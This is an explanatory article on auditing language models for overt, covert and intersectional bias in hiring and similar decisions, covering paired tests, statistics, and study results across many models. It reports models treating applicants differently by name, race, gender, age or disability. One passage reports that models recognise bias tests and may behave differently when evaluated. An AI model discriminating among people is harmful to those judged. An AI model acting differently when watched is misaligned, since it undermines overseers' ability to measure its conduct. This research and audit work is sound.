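# Intersectional and covert bias in language models' decisions about people

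## How researchers test whether a model treats people differently

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Companies now use these models, or are trying them out, to score job applications, recommend credit and draft assessments of how urgently patients need care. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which supplies AI screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

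Researchers test whether a model's answer changes with the group a person seems to belong to when everything else about the case stays the same. The obvious test is to state the person's race or gender, change it, and compare the answers. This test can miss two kinds of bias. A model shows intersectional bias when, for example, it treats Black women in a way that can't be predicted from how it treats Black people and how it treats women. It shows covert bias when it treats people unevenly based on a dialect or some other hint of their group, even if it treats them evenly when the text names the group. Bias that appears when the group is named is called overt.

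### What a model's decision is

A language model's "decision" about a person is text that someone, or another program, then acts on. Gao and colleagues instructed models to act as a hiring manager, showed them a job posting and one candidate's profile, and accepted only a one-word answer, yes or no. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had models judge the same applications in three ways, by giving a priority score from 1 to 5, by answering a yes-or-no question, and by ordering four applications, with ties allowed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked for an annual salary in dollars, a ranked list of ten suitable jobs, and a recommendation of at most three sentences. They measure the recommendation as a separate output because a model's written reasons are not a record of how it reached its other answers. The format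 is called a rating when the model judges one person at a time and a ranking when it orders several people side by side. Researchers disagree about whether the choice between the two changes the verdict on a model.

A model's answers depend on how its developer trained it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting model can barely hold a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, and it supplies George W. Bush but then moves on to plant breeders' rights and the calendar. In post-training, which covers everything after that stage, the model imitates examples of good answers. People also compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict their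 preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model to score well by that prediction. More recently, developers have added practice on tasks whose answers a program can check. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gives the goal of post-training as "an effective assistant whose behavior aligns with the values" in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Both stages matter for discrimination because the model learns first from what people have written about one another and then from what developers and their raters want to see. The raters are few and not typical, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists their narrowness among the method's limitations. A model's treatment of a group can therefore change from one release to the next even if the pretraining text stays the same.

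### The experiments on employers

The method for detecting unequal treatment is older than language models. Economists needed it because they could not tell from ordinary employment data whether employers discriminate. An employer sees more of an applicant than any survey records, so two workers who look alike to the researcher may have looked different to the person hiring. To get around this, some researchers sent matched pairs of people, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to real interviews. But no two people match in every respect, the testers knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally act on it, and the expense kept the samples small.

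For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. They drew the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped those that people did not read as intended. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap of 3.20 percentage points must come from the names. An extra year of work experience raised the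 callback rate by about 0.4 points, so having a White name increased callbacks by as much as roughly eight more years of experience.

When the same data are counted by advertisement, about 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because they called nobody. The gap arose because 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants, while 3.5% favoured the Black applicants.

This is a paired test, also called a correspondence audit. A decision-maker receives versions of a case that differ in an identity cue, here the name, and the researcher compares the decisions. The method has limits that also apply to later studies that use it. A name only suggests race, and some employers may not have noticed it. People with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group, and callbacks do not show who would be hired.

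Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the test on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a Black name and one with a White name. Firms contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. Because they applied to up to 125 jobs per firm, they could also measure how the gap varied between firms. The racial gap had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap itself. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. There can therefore be a good deal of unequal treatment even when the average gap is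 zero, in a model as much as in a labour market.

### From employers to models

Gao and colleagues used almost the same design to test language models. They took 6,006 real job postings, built four pairs of candidates for each, and put all 24,024 pairs to each of fourteen models. The design is easier to use with models than with employers. An employer who received one résumé under two names would notice, so Kline and colleagues gave their applicants varied histories and left a day or two between pairs. A model that receives each version in a separate request has no memory of the other, so the two texts can be identical except for the name. Researchers can also ask thousands of times at little cost, and can ask an identical question twice to measure how much the answers vary, as Keita and colleagues did with eight résumés.

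A study can collect thousands of answers about only a few applications. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, based largely on twelve applications in each of three fields. If those applications are unusual, sending more requests based on them won't make the results more representative. For this reason, Keita and colleagues, who made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, treat each résumé rather than each answer as the unit of evidence. Gao and colleagues do much the same with job postings.

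A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application side by side, each under a different name, and asked an open question about what the request was for. In 89% of replies, the models described a test of fairness or bias, while none did so when shown a single application. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 seems largely able to tell evaluations from real use, and that this has so far had modest effects on its behaviour.

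### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a yes or a no to both members of 1,000 pairs. Within each pair the applications differ only in a name that suggests group A or group B. The (invented) results are these:

| | B receives yes | B receives no |
|---|---|---|
| A receives yes | 500 pairs | 40 pairs |
| A receives no | 20 pairs | 440 pairs |

The model accepts 540 of 1,000 applicants from group A (54%) and 520 of 1,000 from group B (52%), a gap of 2 percentage points in favour of A. Both applicants succeed in 500 pairs, which add equally to the two rates and so don't affect the gap. Only the A applicant succeeds in 40 pairs and only the B applicant in 20, so the gap is (40 − 20) / 1,000. If the model were much stricter and accepted both applicants in 100 pairs and rejected both in 840, the rates would be 14% and 12%, and the gap would still be 2 points.

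Could chance alone produce this? If the name made no difference, each of the 60 pairs with different decisions would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. Sixty tosses give 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(60 × ½ × ½), about 3.9. Forty lies 2.6 standard deviations above 30. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, puts the same reasoning into one number. Write b for the pairs that favour A and c for the pairs that favour B:

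χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 60 ≈ 6.0

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Without it, the result is 400 / 60, or about 6.7. If the name made no difference, 5% of such studies would produce a value of 3.84 or more, and about 1.4% would produce a value of 6.0 or more. The 1.4% is the p-value, and a p-value below 5% is conventionally called statistically significant.

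The formula leaves out the 940 pairs with matching decisions, because a pair that receives two yeses or two noes doesn't show which group the model favours. Those pairs affect only the size of the gap. If the same 60 differing pairs had come from a total of 100,000, the test would still give 6.0, but the gap would be 0.02 percentage points, which few people would worry about.

Pairing also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. If a researcher treated the two groups as unrelated samples of 1,000 applicants each, the standard error of the gap (its typical error from chance) would be 2.2 points, which is larger than the gap. Analyzing the applicants in pairs reduces the standard error to 0.8 points.

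### Sizes, intervals and many tests at once

Percentage points and percent are easy to confuse, and the field experiments show why the difference matters. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.20 percentage points, which is 50% of the callback rate for Black names. Kline and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points, which is only 9% of the corresponding rate, largely because the firms in their study contacted a much larger share of applicants of both races.

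Scores and salaries are measured in different units, so to compare gaps across them, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the outcome. The result is called Cohen's d. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran measured an average difference of 0.047 points on a five-point scale. Scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so d is about 0.04, which is below the 0.2 commonly considered small.

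For paired data, a variant called d_z divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences, but it can mislead when reported alone. When Keita and colleagues presented each résumé once as a man's and once as a woman's, GPT-4o-mini, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, estimated pay $899 higher on average for the male version, and Mistral estimated it $2,088 higher. Yet d_z was 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.16 for Mistral, because Mistral's differences varied far more from résumé to résumé. Ranking the models by d_z alone would put GPT-4o-mini first, even though Mistral's pay gap was more than twice as large.

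A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured its gap. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. In the invented example, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. An interval that includes zero can be weak evidence of equal treatment, because a wide interval may also include a serious gap.

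Studies of models usually run many tests because they compare several groups, models and question formats. At the 5% level, about one test in twenty will come out significant even when there is no real difference. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each of the two recruiter roles they gave the models, so about 28 per role would be significant even if no real differences existed. The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For the fourteen models of Gao and colleagues, this lowers the threshold for race to 0.36%, and two models' gaps that were significant at 5% no longer are. The invented example, at 1.4%, would not be significant at this threshold either.

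The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it also misses some real effects. Many researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results they report. In the Benjamini-Hochberg version, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. They keep every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Kline and colleagues used a related method to name 23 firms that discriminate against Black applicants. With the rate held at 5%, they could expect at least 22 of the 23 to be correct.

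### Combinations and unnamed groups

A gap in how a model treats people may depend on a combination of attributes rather than on a single one. Kline and colleagues' experiment found such a gap among employers. A female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points for White applicants and lowered it by 0.7 for Black applicants. Neither effect is more than marginally significant alone, but the 1.4-point difference between them is significant. The two effects cancel when averaged over race, so a researcher who varied only gender would have found no gap, and one who varied only race would have missed that a Black name lowered the contact rate more for women than for men. To detect this pattern in a model, a researcher has to vary the attributes together and compare the outcome for each combination with what their separate effects would predict.

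Another open question is whether a gap appears only when the group goes unnamed. None of the résumés in the two field experiments stated anyone's race, so strictly speaking every racial gap they found is covert. But passers-by in Chicago easily identified the race that most of the names suggested, so such names work almost like labels. Dialect and club membership are less direct cues. If post-training has made a model careful wherever race is mentioned, that care may not extend to cues its developers never thought of. A paired test with explicit labels would then find no gap, even if the model treats the same people worse when the label is removed. To check for this, researchers need two sets of pairs, one that names the group and one that only hints at it.

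## What changing the name on a résumé does

The simplest paired test varies one attribute at a time, usually by changing the name. In most models released since 2024, this test finds a small gap in favour of Black candidates, women or both. Employers in the US field experiments favoured white candidates, as did at least one early model. Several researchers attribute the change to post-training, but the evidence is mixed.

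### Fourteen models, one test

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, on 24,024 pairs of candidates. The jobs were entry-level openings at large US firms, and the names came from the lists that Bertrand and Mullainathan, and Kline and colleagues, had used in their studies of employers. Each request described the job only by its firm, title, location and date. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. They also switched off the hidden reasoning that newer OpenAI models can do before they answer, so the results for those models may not hold when the reasoning is on.

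The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, accepted candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with Black names (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43). It accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. Kline and colleagues measured almost the same gap among employers, 2.1 points, but GPT-3.5 was far more lenient, accepting 91% of candidates. Because it rejected so few people, a 2-point gap means it rejected candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names.

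All thirteen later models favoured Black names, by 0.14 to 3.01 points. Nine of these gaps are significant at the 5% level, and seven remain so after the Bonferroni correction.

To test for gender bias, Gao and colleagues compared men's and women's names of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two had no significant gap.

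The table gives each gap in percentage points and the group the model favoured. A gap marked "n.s." is not significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 White | 1.92 men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 0.35 Black, n.s. | 5.80 women |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 0.61 Black | 1.85 women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 3.01 Black | 0.84 women |
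| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | 0.16 Black, n.s. | 0.53 women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 0.37 Black | 0.03 women, n.s. |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 0.16 Black, n.s. | 0.68 women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 1.04 Black | 2.12 women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 0.70 Black | 0.41 women |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | 0.40 Black | no result |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Feb 2026 | 1.04 Black | 0.63 women |
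| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 0.14 Black, n.s. | 0.11 men, n.s. |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | 0.67 Black | 0.18 women |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 1.60 Black | 0.67 women |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini had a race gap of roughly zero. Across the same three models, the gender gap went from favouring men to favouring women to roughly zero. Other developers' models did not follow this pattern. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had no significant race gap, so a model's size may matter as well as its release date. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

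OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although Gao and colleagues used the same prompt and the same kind of profile in both. They do not explain the difference, which is more than five times as large as any gap in the table.

### Earlier and conflicting results

Several early studies found that models penalised minority applicants, much as employers did. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko found that GPT-4 and other models gave less favourable advice when a name suggested a woman or a member of a racial minority. Keita and colleagues list other examples in their review. When Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) had models write emails announcing hiring decisions, the models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the prompt. In tests by Wilson and Caliskan (2024),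 models that match résumés to jobs favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found a different result when they tested models of the same period. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and the transcript of a recorded interview. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by replacing the name, title, pronouns and college. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral summarised each candidate and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

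Gaebler and colleagues then used GPT-3.5 to check whether the pattern depended on details of the test. It persisted when they reworded the prompt in four ways, left out the interview, told the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination, and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, describes the models as "slightly favoring women and non-White candidates". By publication, the team had tested eleven models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*.

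The two studies therefore disagree about GPT-3.5, which favoured White and male candidates in one and minority and female candidates in the other. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, so an update may explain the conflict. The task may also explain it, since one study asked for a yes or no about a short profile and the other for a rating of a long application. Nobody has run both tests on the same version. But Gaebler and colleagues also tested other models from 2023, such as Claude 2, and models across their panel generally favoured women and minorities.

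Other studies of gender also make it doubtful that the results changed abruptly in 2024. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises JobFair, a test of ten models in healthcare, finance and construction, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were significantly biased against men in all three industries. It also describes Rozado's study of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Llama 2, on 120 real résumés. Taken together, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé.

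A model that favours women in hiring can still favour men in pay. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked what salary to offer, every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended less for women on average. Keita and colleagues likewise found that all five of their models gave higher average salary estimates for the male version of a résumé, by about 1% to 3%, although the versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in name and pronouns.

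The wording of the job advertisement can also reverse the direction of racial bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-White candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it used the language of cultural fit. The size of the gap varies between studies too. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates in realistic settings. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons and found no gaps that remained statistically significant after correction.

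The evidence that recent models favour Black and female candidates is stronger than the evidence that earlier models favoured White men, because several research groups found the recent pattern using different designs. In Gao and colleagues' data, the only evidence that 2023 models as a generation favoured White men in hiring comes from GPT-3.5.

### Why the direction may have changed

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for White names that it had learned from its pretraining text. They suggest that developers then overcorrected when training later models, and have since improved their methods so that the gap is settling near zero. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that post-training efforts to correct bias caused the gaps they found, but offer this only as a hypothesis.

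In Gao and colleagues' panel, the timing fits. They also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, as we would expect if the same training caused both. But their published figures support this only weakly. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation is about 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, had by far the largest gender gap but no significant race gap. Nearly all the later models favor both Black and female candidates, but those with larger race gaps do not tend to have larger gender gaps.

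The evidence that gaps are now settling near zero comes mostly from OpenAI's models. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-5.1, all released in 2026, still significantly favoured Black names.

Comparing finished models also cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because developers change the pretraining text, model size and much else between releases. A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. Two research groups did this in 2026 and got different results.

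*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten matched pairs of pretrained and post-trained models. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. The pretrained models slightly favoured women and Black candidates. Post-training made both advantages about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Across all twenty post-trained models, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than equally qualified men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be chosen than White ones.

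Two findings weaken this apparently strong evidence for overcorrection. First, the pretrained models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Post-training multiplied the weight they gave to education, experience, grades and skills by roughly 3.5 to 4.5, so some of the growth in the gaps may come from models responding more strongly to the whole application. Second, the pretrained models already leaned slightly towards Black candidates, so post-training had no average preference for White candidates to reverse.

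Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar comparison on ten models from ten developers, but used names to signal race and gender. Post-training shifted the race gap by an average of 1.5 points towards Black applicants. Nearly all of this shift came from two models that had a large bias towards White names before post-training and little or no bias towards Black names after it. Google's Gemma 3 went from favouring White names by 7.1 points to favouring them by 0.2, and IBM's Granite 4 went from favouring White names by 6.5 points to favouring Black names by 1.0.

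The open model Olmo 3 moved in the other direction. Its developer publishes versions from several stages of training, so Bone and colleagues could see when the gap changed. The pretrained version favoured Black names by 2.0 points, but the gap was no longer significant after the first stage of post-training. During that stage, the penalty for applicants over 40 rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points. Eight of the ten models treated older applicants worse after post-training than before.

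The two studies may disagree partly because they signalled race differently. A model could learn to respond to the word "Black" without responding the same way to the name Jamal. Post-training can change these gaps considerably, but it does not switch every model from preferring White candidates to preferring Black ones.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) proposes a narrower kind of overcorrection. Törnberg gave 19 models short biographies that differed only in the name and asked yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 models judged people with Black names more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 points. But 18 of the 19 judged them less self-disciplined, by an average of 6.0 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected name bias in hiring judgements, which outsiders test most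 often, but left the stereotypes behind it largely intact.

Olmo 3's training data offers some indirect support for the idea that models improve on what developers emphasise. Wang and colleagues searched the model's safety training data for conversations that argue for a group's equal standing, and found 40% fewer about disability than about race. This matches the order of the gaps, since disabled candidates fared worst. Neither Törnberg nor Wang and colleagues tested the idea directly by changing the mix of examples, retraining the model and measuring the gaps again.

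### When equal averages hide unequal decisions

Unequal decisions can cancel out within a single model, as they did between firms in Kline and colleagues' results on gender. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant race gap, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 of Gao and colleagues' pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5. The newer model's average gap is smaller because its differences nearly cancelled out, with 904 pairs favouring the Black name and 871 the White name. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with names, because a model can answer identical requests differently even at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues do not report repeating requests to measure how often this happened.

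Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, measured both kinds of variation. They built 1,073 résumés from standard US descriptions of job tasks and matched them with real job postings. Four models then summarised each application twice under each of eight names, one for each combination of four races and two genders, producing 982,656 summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing how well the candidate suited the job. The researchers told the models to leave out gender and other sensitive details.

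The names made almost no difference to the average length or tone of the summaries, and the factual sentences stayed largely accurate. In three of the four models, however, large differences in the fourth sentence were more common when the name changed than when the request was repeated with the same name. For one chief executive's application, Llama referred to "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and to "staff management" under a Black man's. Only the second phrase presents managing staff as experience the applicant already has.

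To see whether such differences matter, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. When the models scored the original résumés, average scores differed between the eight groups. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the fourth sentence of summaries that Gemma had written, its scores did not differ significantly between the groups, so an audit of these scores that compared only group averages would find nothing wrong.

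But the scores for any one candidate now varied more. GPT-4o-mini's highest and lowest scores for the same candidate differed by at least 2 points in 5.4% of cases with the original résumés and in 14.0% with the fourth sentence alone. For Gemma, the share rose from 8.1% to 20.6%. The summaries almost never contained a name, so the scoring model had little chance to favour a group directly, but its scores changed with small differences in wording between versions.

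These differences can decide who gets an interview. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 6, and k of a candidate's eight versions reach that score. The eight versions form 28 possible pairs, and the share of pairs with different outcomes is

k(8 − k) / 28

If all eight versions pass, the share is zero. If four pass, it is 16/28, or 57%. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, the average share across all candidates rose from 5.6% with the original résumés to 8.8% with the fourth sentence alone. With Gemma, it rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. An applicant can lose an interview that the same application would have won under another name, even if no group loses on average.

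Much of this instability appears even when the name stays the same. Nghiem and colleagues selected the applications where a new name caused an unusually large change in the fourth sentence. In 72% to 88% of them, running the model again with the same name also caused an unusually large change. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. Changing the name therefore mostly affects applications that the model already summarises inconsistently. An employer could find roughly three quarters of the applications strongly affected by a name change, without knowing anyone's race or gender, by summarising each application twice under the applicant's own name. A person could then review those with large differences.

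## What makes a bias intersectional and how to test for it

The idea of intersectional bias comes from US employment law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined three cases in which Black women had sued their employers. In one, five women argued that General Motors' seniority system perpetuated past discrimination. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. The court found no past sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women join another race case against the company. It would not let them combine the two grounds, because it knew of no decision that treated Black women as a separate protected class.

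Crenshaw concluded that under this approach the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She argued that adding a study of sexism to a study of racism would not solve the problem, because the experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several at once, may hit someone standing in the middle. Black women may meet discrimination that resembles what white women meet, what Black men meet, or the two combined. They may also meet discrimination against them specifically as Black women, and only this kind goes beyond the sum of racism and sexism.

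### The sum and the departure from it

To test a model for such a bias, researchers turn the claim into arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no decision and two attributes. Write p₀₀ for the acceptance rate of people with neither attribute, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for people with only one of them, and p₁₁ for people with both. If each attribute has the same effect with or without the other, the rate for the combination should be

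additive prediction = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀

The interaction is the observed rate minus this prediction:

interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), a guide for epidemiologists, uses the same formula. A bias counts as intersectional when the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

In Kline and colleagues' experiment on employers, the interaction is −1.4 points, which is the effect of a female name among Black applicants minus its effect among white applicants. Subtracting the race gap among men from the race gap among women gives the same number. We can't tell from the interaction which group the employers treated unusually, because the four rates are consistent with either a particular bias against Black women or a particular preference for white women.

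The formula leaves out most of Crenshaw's theory. She was writing about whose experience courts and political movements take as the standard case, and acceptance rates cannot settle that. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) adds that what people experience differs from what a regression measures. An employer could mistreat Black women in a way it mistreats nobody else and still pay them what the separate effects of race and gender predict. The tutorial therefore says that failing to find an interaction neither proves nor disproves that intersectional experiences exist. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test for interactions in language models, likewise treats the interaction as only a working definition.

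An auditor who reported only interactions would also miss harms that Crenshaw counted. If a model takes 5 points off women's scores and 8 points off Black applicants' scores, Black women lose 13 points, but the interaction is zero.

### Adding up, being worst off, and interacting

Audits often confuse three findings: that two biases add up, that people with both attributes fare worse than people with only one, and that the attributes interact. Suppose a model accepts 60% of white men, 55% of white women and 52% of Black men. The additive prediction for Black women is 47%. The table shows three rates at which the model might actually accept them.

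| Black women accepted | Lower than for white women and Black men? | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | Yes | 0 |
| 40% | Yes | −7 points |
| 52% | No | +5 points |

If the rate for Black women is 47%, they are the worst-off group, but only because the racial bias and the gender bias add up. At 40%, their rate is 7 points lower than the two biases together explain. At 52%, they have the same rate as Black men, so they are not uniquely badly off. Race and gender still interact in that case, because gender affects the rate for white applicants but not for Black ones.

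The 52% case can arise when only one of the two attributes affects a model's decision. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern when models answered opinion surveys as people with two stated traits, whereas real respondents' opinions were close to the sum of the traits' separate effects. An interaction is therefore not necessarily an extra harm, so researchers have to report its sign as well as its size.

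Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, give these patterns separate names. Discrimination is "multiple" when the effects of two attributes only add, "intersectional" when the attributes interact but neither has an effect of its own, and "compounded" when both attributes have their own effects and also interact. This definition of "intersectional" is stricter than most researchers', since it excludes the 40% case above. Kanubala and Valera then generated artificial loan decisions with each kind of bias built in and applied existing measures of intersectional fairness to them. The measures responded more strongly to additive biases than to interactions.

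### How a common criterion goes wrong

Audits of language models commonly report a bias as intersectional when a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues call this the single-attribute criterion. As the 47% case shows, two biases in the same direction are enough to satisfy it. The problem gets worse when an audit measures several outcomes, because the two biases can then concern different outcomes.

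Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model that judges how anxious and how depressed a described person is. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, it will rate a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. To express this as one distance, we can treat the two scales as directions at right angles and use Pythagoras' theorem:

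√(3² + 4²) = 5

The Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference, while the woman is 3 points away and the Muslim is 4. The criterion flags the Muslim woman because she is farther away than either, even though her position is exactly where adding the separate effects of gender and religion would put her.

The general rule takes only a line of algebra. Let u and v be the separate shifts that two attributes cause, each a list with one number per outcome, and let v be the shorter. With no interaction, the combination shifts by u + v. The criterion fires if this is longer than u, and the squared lengths differ by

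|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2(u·v)

Here u·v is the dot product, which comes from multiplying the two shifts outcome by outcome and adding the results. It is positive when the shifts point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other. So in the absence of any interaction, the criterion fires exactly when

u·v > −½|v|²

Two shifts of equal length meet this condition whenever the angle between them is below 120 degrees. Unrelated biases meet it easily, and so do biases that partly offset each other.

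The criterion can also miss real interactions. Suppose one attribute raises a person's anxiety rating by 3 points and another lowers it by 3, so the additive prediction for someone with both is no change. If the model instead rates people with both attributes 2 points higher, there is a 2-point interaction, but it does not meet the criterion because 2 is less than 3.

### A test against the sum

Rahul and colleagues replaced the criterion with a test they call ADDIS, which measures how far each combination lies from the additive prediction. They used 10,000 invented people in India, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. Each person appears in one of 50 short scenes, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry. The models rated every person on 82 questionnaire statements, such as "This person is the life of the party," one at a time. The researchers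 analysed the ratings item by item and as scores on nine scales, including extraversion, anxiety and depression.

They tested every pair of values, such as transgender and poor, that at least 50 of the people shared. They excluded pairs of caste and religion because many castes occur in only some religions. That left 738 pairs.

The test starts with a regression that predicts each person's ratings from a constant plus one number for each of the person's six attribute values. It has no terms for combinations, so its predictions add up the attributes' separate effects. It includes all six attributes even when the test concerns only two. Otherwise, if the elderly transgender people in the sample included more poor people than usual, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction between gender identity and age.

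The next step is to subtract the predicted ratings from the actual ones and average the remainders over everyone who shares the pair. Random errors tend to cancel in this average, while an interaction pushes all the remainders the same way. The researchers measure the interaction by the length of the average remainder, which they call the additive residual distance. This length doesn't depend on the interaction's direction. It is measured from the averages of all groups, whereas the formula for four acceptance rates uses one reference group. In a balanced design with two values per attribute, the distance is a quarter of the interaction in that formula, so readers can't compare the two figures directly.

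A distance is never negative, so noise alone produces one above zero. The researchers therefore need artificial data without interactions to estimate how large the distance would be by chance. The common method of randomly shuffling identity labels among the people removes the separate effects of gender, caste and every other attribute along with the interactions. The distance is then larger in the real data than in the shuffled data whenever identity has any effect, even without interactions.

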